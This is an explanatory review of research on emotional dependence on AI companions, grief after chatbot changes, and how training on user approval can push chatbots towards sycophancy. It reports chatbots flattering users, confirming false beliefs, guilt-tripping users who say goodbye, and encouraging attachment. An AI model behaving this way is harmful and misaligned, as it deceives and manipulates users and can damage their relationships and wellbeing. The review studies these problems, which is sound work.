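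Liu, Shih and colleagues surveyed 666 users of AI companions in China and found that people whose AI satisfied more of their needs for connection, freedom and competence also scored higher on problematic emotional dependence (β = 0.32). This could mean that a satisfying companion is harder to give up. But the dependence questionnaire covers feeling understood by the AI as well as losing control, so part of the link may exist because both measures partly reflect a good relationship with the AI.

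The research is also limited. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications on dependence and related ideas. Only 22 reported new data, and Yan rated the evidence as weaker in 16 of those and moderate in the other six.

Neither label is well established for chatbot users in general. But someone can be harmed without a diagnosis, as when a woman loses her job because she can't stop role-playing at night. The label matters more for treatment, because different problems may need different help. Shen and colleagues suggest, for example, that finding a substitute activity may work better for people hooked on role-play than for others.

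### When a company changes the chatbot

Kirk and colleagues' trial showed that people can be a little sad to part from a chatbot after a month. Companies have unintentionally run much harsher tests by changing their products. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, without warning. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people had grown fond of, with GPT-5. Users hadn't chosen either change, so the distress that followed is less likely to come from whatever leads people to quit a chatbot voluntarily.

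*Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), by De Freitas, Castelo and others, compared Reddit posts from before and after each change. Posts became more negative after both changes. Replika users reacted more strongly, with more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more statements that the companion they knew was gone. On both platforms, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

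An earlier paper on the Replika change, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), attributes the reaction to a perceived change in the chatbot's identity. People judge whether someone is still the same person more by deep traits, such as personality and memory, than by appearance, so a Replika that suddenly refused intimacy could seem like someone else even though its name and face were the same.

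Customers also get angry when a company takes away something they paid for, so the researchers asked Replika users how disappointed they would be to lose various things and how much they would mourn them. The users expected losing their AI companion to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite app, brand, car or game character. But they expected to mourn the companion more than anything else they were asked about except a pet. Their answers suggest that the companion was more than a product to them, although people may not be good at predicting their own grief.

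Users' grief over losing a chatbot helps to distinguish attachment from addiction. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens Replika users' reactions to withdrawal symptoms. If people crave only the activity, another chatbot that does the same thing should relieve them, as another brand of cigarette would relieve a smoker. But some ChatGPT users mourned GPT-4o even though a newer model was available at once, which suggests that they were attached to that particular model.

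*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of China's new AI rules, describes research on other users who moved a companion to another platform or to their own computer, then wondered whether it was still the same companion. Their doubts make more sense if they had bonded with a particular character.

### Nineteen changes on Reddit

The changes to Replika and GPT-4o became famous because they upset so many people. To see whether other changes had similar effects, Do, Yuan and colleagues (*Disrupted Companionship*, 2026) listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered, restricted or shut down an AI that people used for company. Nineteen of these had a clear date and enough Reddit posts to analyse, about 7.1 million posts and comments in all.

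For each change, they compared the 90 days before it with the two weeks after. In simplified form, their model is

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \lambda x_t + D_t(\theta + \psi t)$$

Here *y* is how often a type of language, such as stressed-sounding language, appears on day *t*, where *t* is counted from the change. α is the starting level and β is the trend before the change. *x* is the same measure in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and should reflect news or seasons that affect everyone. *D* is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on. θ is therefore the immediate jump at the change, and ψ is how much the trend shifts afterwards.

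The table shows the increases as changes in odds. The researchers also compared changes that removed something people needed to continue the relationship with changes that didn't. They also compared companies that gave practical help, such as a way to export conversations, with companies that gave none.

| Language suggesting | Average jump | Extra jump if the relationship couldn't continue as before | Extra jump if the company gave no practical help |
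|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10% | None detected | None detected |
| Stress | 6% | 12% | None detected |
| Suicidal thoughts | 12% | 46% | None detected |
| Loneliness | None detected | 35% | 49% |
| Depression | None detected | 10% | 8% |

The average jumps are small. If 2% of posts sounded anxious before a change, a 10% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%, or one more post in 500. The rise in suicidal language is also uncertain, because the margin of error runs from about 1% lower to 25% higher.

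Stress seems to have faded quickly. In the model, it jumps by 0.056 and then falls by 0.0038 a day, so only about 0.003 of the increase would remain after 14 days. The decline is uncertain too, and the data end after two weeks, so we don't know whether some people stayed distressed for months.

These figures describe forums as a whole rather than individual users. The share of distressed posts can rise after a change because upset users who normally never post come to Reddit, even if the regulars feel no different. The programs that classified the posts also rely on words and short phrases, so they may not distinguish between grief, suicidal thoughts and exaggeration when a user writes that the company "killed" her companion and that she can't live without him.

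The sample of changes is also skewed, because Do and colleagues included a change only if the chatbot disappeared altogether or there was a record of users objecting. Their averages therefore probably overstate what happens after a typical update.

### What grief shows about life before the loss

People's grief at losing a chatbot companion shows that it mattered to them, but not whether it was good for them. A widow may grieve for her husband whether he made her happy or kept her from her friends. Losing the companion may also cause distress that people wouldn't have had if they had never used it, just as giving up coffee can cause headaches.

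Users' distress after a companion changes is evidence that they feel worse just after losing it than they did while they had it. To find out whether the companion had improved their wellbeing, we would need to compare their wellbeing while they had it with what it would have been if they had never started using it. Replika users on Reddit sounded lonelier in the year after they first posted about the app, and sadder when it changed. Both could have happened if the companion had harmed them, or if it had comforted lonely people through a bad year.

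Tracking people's wellbeing for months after they lose a companion would be more informative. If their wellbeing dips and then returns to its old level, the companion probably made little lasting difference. If it ends up higher, the companion may have been bad for them, perhaps by taking up evenings that they now spend with friends. If it stays lower, the companion may have been good for them, or losing it may have done lasting damage. A two-week study of Reddit posts can't distinguish between these outcomes.

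The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks cannot show how suddenly losing an AI partner affects someone, because most participants used ChatGPT for work and knew the break would end.

One of the changes Do and colleagues list could provide a better test. In late 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. Over the following months, researchers could compare the wellbeing of users just under 18, who lost their companions, with that of users who had just turned 18 and kept them. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so the comparison would come close to a randomised trial of taking a companion away. However, some 17-year-olds will have lied about their age, and the older ones would soon turn 18 and regain access.

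Even a bond that helps someone exposes them to a company's decisions, and a more dependent person has more to lose, so dependence can be a risk for people whose wellbeing is fine today. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests looking at how well people adapt. It distinguishes a meaningful bond, and an understandable reaction to losing it, from repeated difficulty adapting that causes lasting distress or disrupts daily life. This distinction is still a proposal, but it would keep researchers from counting a week of sadness as a disorder.

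Some of the pain also depends on how companies make the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users get no closure when a companion ends and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI character was about to disappear, and the warning helped the most attached people most. Yet companies gave adequate notice in only 10 of the 30 cases on Do and colleagues' list, and practical help in only eight.

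## What users' ratings say about their wellbeing

Companies change their chatbots partly in response to what users seem to like. They learn this from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two replies shown side by side, and records of who comes back. These signals don't measure how a user's life is going a month later.

### From a click to a trained model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' approval influences ChatGPT's training. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a message, several reward signals score them, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like those that scored well. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others concern whether users like the reply.

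People can't rate every reply that a model writes in training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their approval. It gives each reply a score *r*. Developers typically fit the scores so that the probability of a user preferring reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister, who no longer answers her messages. The chatbot could tell her she did nothing wrong (reply A), or sympathise but suggest that she apologise for her part (reply B). If 60 of 100 such users prefer A, its score will be about 0.4 higher than B's, for example 1.2 compared with 0.8.

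Training can turn this modest preference into a near-certainty. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the best balance between reward and penalty is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Here π is the probability that the model writes a reply, before or after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally wrote A and B equally often and β is 0.1, it will end up writing A about 55 times as often as B, or 98% of the time.

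Suppose that a month later, 30 of every 100 women who got reply A are speaking to their sisters again, compared with 50 of every 100 who got B. Before training, when half the women got each reply, 40 in 100 reconciled. After training, only about 30 do. But the average approval score has risen from 1.0 to 1.2, so the company sees an improvement. The training data didn't include the reconciliations, which happened after the clicks.

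These numbers are invented, and real training combines approval with other signals and may stop well short of this balance. Training on approval also does this harm only if the reply people prefer today serves them worse a month later. If they prefer the reply that serves them better, the same training makes the chatbot better for them.

### Highly rated conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for signs of such a conflict in real conversations. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Because transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, the researchers mainly assessed the potential for disempowerment.

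Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. Its grades were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases. This test is lenient because it counts confusing "mild" with "moderate" as agreement, even though the comparison of users' ratings included only conversations graded "moderate" or "severe".

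Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of problem.

The ratings come from a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole set.

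| Kind of disempowerment | Example | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms that the user is under surveillance | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Claude declares the user's partner "toxic" | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Claude writes a break-up message for the user to send | Above average | Well below average |

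Users who appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts rated the conversations lower. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted because it didn't sound like them. Part of this drop comes from the method, since the researchers treated regret as a sign that someone had acted. They could easily have missed people who sent Claude's message and were delighted with the result.

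People who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Users have no reason to click thumbs-down over a harm they haven't noticed, so ratings may reflect only the harms that users notice.

The higher ratings don't prove that users prefer disempowering replies. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might have valued Claude's clear explanation of tenancy law rather than its claim that her landlord was a narcissist. Users also didn't rate alternative replies to the same message, and people who ask a chatbot for verdicts may give higher ratings in general. However, the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more highly than technical ones.

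An exchange can also have potential for disempowerment without harming the user. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult email may be delegating sensibly, and Sharma and colleagues point out that patients similarly defer to doctors. The researchers did not measure the users' wellbeing.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would steer Claude towards the disempowering replies that users seemed to like. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to select the best reply from increasingly large samples. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies should have grown with the sample size, but it barely changed in either direction. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies,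 neither made the problem noticeably worse nor corrected it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can include an alternative reply for comparison, which the Claude ratings lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that endorsed what a person had done with replies that disapproved of it.

The researchers first checked how often 11 models endorse users' actions. They report that the models did so 49% more often than humans. This figure appears to be an average difference in percentage points, which would make the gap larger than a 49% relative increase. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had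 decided that these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The table shows how answers differed after sycophantic replies, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

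| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser labelled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Because the researchers controlled the replies, these experiments are much better evidence than the Claude ratings that people can prefer replies that make them behave worse.

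Users' preference for sycophancy was fairly mild, though. In the live chats, sycophancy raised the quality rating by about 9%, which implies the disapproving model still averaged roughly 5 out of 7. People don't seem to hate being challenged. But training can greatly amplify a small preference, as the example of the two sisters shows.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a chatbot sound colder would probably not solve the problem. Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how much the advice had affected them. They gave higher ratings to replies they believed a human had written, but those replies influenced them no more than identical ones labelled as AI.

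The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people more apologetic, rather than from sycophantic replies making them less so. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and someone whose flatmate bullies her may be right not to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes (preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, but the participants had no real relationship to lose.

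All three experiments measured what people said immediately after one exchange. The researchers didn't check whether participants made up with the other person, or how they felt a month later. If a chatbot repeatedly persuades someone not to apologise, that person could plausibly lose friends and become lonelier, but the experiments didn't test this.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. The New York Times reported that when one user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

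OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

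Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. These users liked the new version and, according to employees who spoke to The New York Times, were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

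In this episode, approval data helped push a widely used model towards flattery. OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the approval data contributed. The episode also lasted only a few days, which was too short to learn anything about users' wellbeing.

Users' complaints also helped to end the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, but they came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Flattery may also please people in a single reply but annoy them over a weekend, much as the appeal of the warm chatbots faded over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial. However, OpenAI's chief executive said that the version the company restored was also somewhat sycophantic, and some people stayed so fond of GPT-4o that they protested when the company moved to retire it in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

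### Keeping people after they say goodbye

By the time of the update, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable for many uses, since a person who opens ChatGPT every morning to practise Spanish probably finds that it helps. In October 2025, however, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a goal can pressure a company to bring back whatever kept people talking.

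Engagement with companion apps can rise without people enjoying themselves more. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user of six apps. It held 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. The researchers counted a response as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss. Manipulative responses followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, the wellbeing app.

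The paper's overall figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish; including all six apps would lower it to 31%. The audit also doesn't show that the companies intended any of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters. On Character.AI at least, users write the characters, so a character may cling to people because the user who created it made it possessive.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied in one of six ways, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

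| Response to the goodbye | Example | Average time they stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint of something to come | "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
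| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative responses kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. The abstract gives the increase as up to 14-fold, but even the most effective response kept people less than a minute and a half longer.

In the researchers' statistical model, curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people kept writing just to be polite. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include all of these.

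Guilt didn't explain the effect either, and the neediest message was the least effective of the five. Both findings count against De Freitas's later argument that needy messages work by appealing to people's urge to look after the chatbot. He predicts that such messages will affect people more if they are already attached to a companion, which is plausible, since these participants had chatted with theirs for only 15 minutes.

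The experiment measured how long people stayed, not whether they came back. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. So a tactic that prolongs a conversation could reduce later visits, and a company that tracked only return visits over several months might drop it. But people don't always quit when they intend to, and someone with few other people to talk to may resent the pressure and still return.

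### What ratings get right

Without ratings, developers would know much less about when their chatbots fail. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, such as the chatbot misunderstanding the question, inventing a train time or lecturing the user. Users are good judges of such failures, and a model trained on their ratings will often become more helpful.

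Ratings also let people decide for themselves what they want from a chatbot. If a company trained a model to give people what it thought was good for them, it would impose its own idea of a good life on millions of people. A widower who wants company in the evening may not want a chatbot that keeps sending him to a bereavement group. Sharma and colleagues take this worry seriously, arguing that people have to discover their own values and that high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to AI, not only a weakness in short-term feedback.

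People may judge a conversation differently after seeing its results than they did in the first minute. The users who regretted sending messages Claude had written rated those conversations poorly once they had seen the result. Developers could ask people about advice a month after they received it, which would respect their judgement while giving them more evidence. People might still misremember the advice or credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway, and those who had come to believe something false might still approve of the advice.

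In the four-week ChatGPT trial, users' satisfaction was not significantly linked to any of the outcomes, so high ratings are not in themselves a warning sign.

### Tests of the chatbot's behaviour

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would detect flattery that people tire of, but it wouldn't show whether someone who stayed satisfied with a chatbot for a year was seeing less of their friends.

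OpenAI has since estimated how many users show signs of emotional attachment, and ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed the breaks after the trial with MIT, but some colleagues thought the trial was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not pursue the idea for months.

Outside researchers are building their own tests. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play four users, among them a student and a recently widowed retiree, who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot. In different versions, the user treated the chatbot as human, expressed affection, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. In a control version, the user did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 rounds each with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Two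 other models then scored every reply on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 meant keeping a boundary, 1 meant neutral, and 3 meant actively encouraging the attachment.

Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model, so even the highest average was about neutral, but these averages include the control conversations. When users escalated in all three ways, the Grok models and the newer of the two Gemini models scored above 1.5 by the twelfth round. In one reply, Gemini told the widower that he was "never 'gone' from my perspective". Models from the same company usually had similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter more.

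No humans scored the replies. The two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but the gaps between models differed. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest in Claude Sonnet 4's scores and 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's. Claude models came out best, and Claude Sonnet 4 also played the users, but GPT-5.2's similar ranking makes favouritism a less likely explanation. In seven of 24 comparisons, pressure from the user made a model more encouraging by one judge's scores and less encouraging by the other's.

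CoMPASS measures how a chatbot behaves and contains no information about anyone's wellbeing, because its users aren't real people. INTIMA, a test described by Singh and colleagues, also measures only chatbot behaviour, by scoring a model's replies to 368 single messages. A third test, AnthroBench, checked its measurements of humanlike behaviour in a study of 1,101 people. That makes the measurements more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that humanlike behaviour is bad for people.

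Such tests are useful because a developer can run them in a day and fix a model before anyone becomes attached to it. But a better score may not make users better off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used colder chatbots were slightly less sad at parting but no healthier, emotionally or socially, after a month. To validate a test like CoMPASS, researchers would need to randomly assign real users to models with high or low scores, let them talk for as long as they liked, and measure their loneliness and time with other people several months later.
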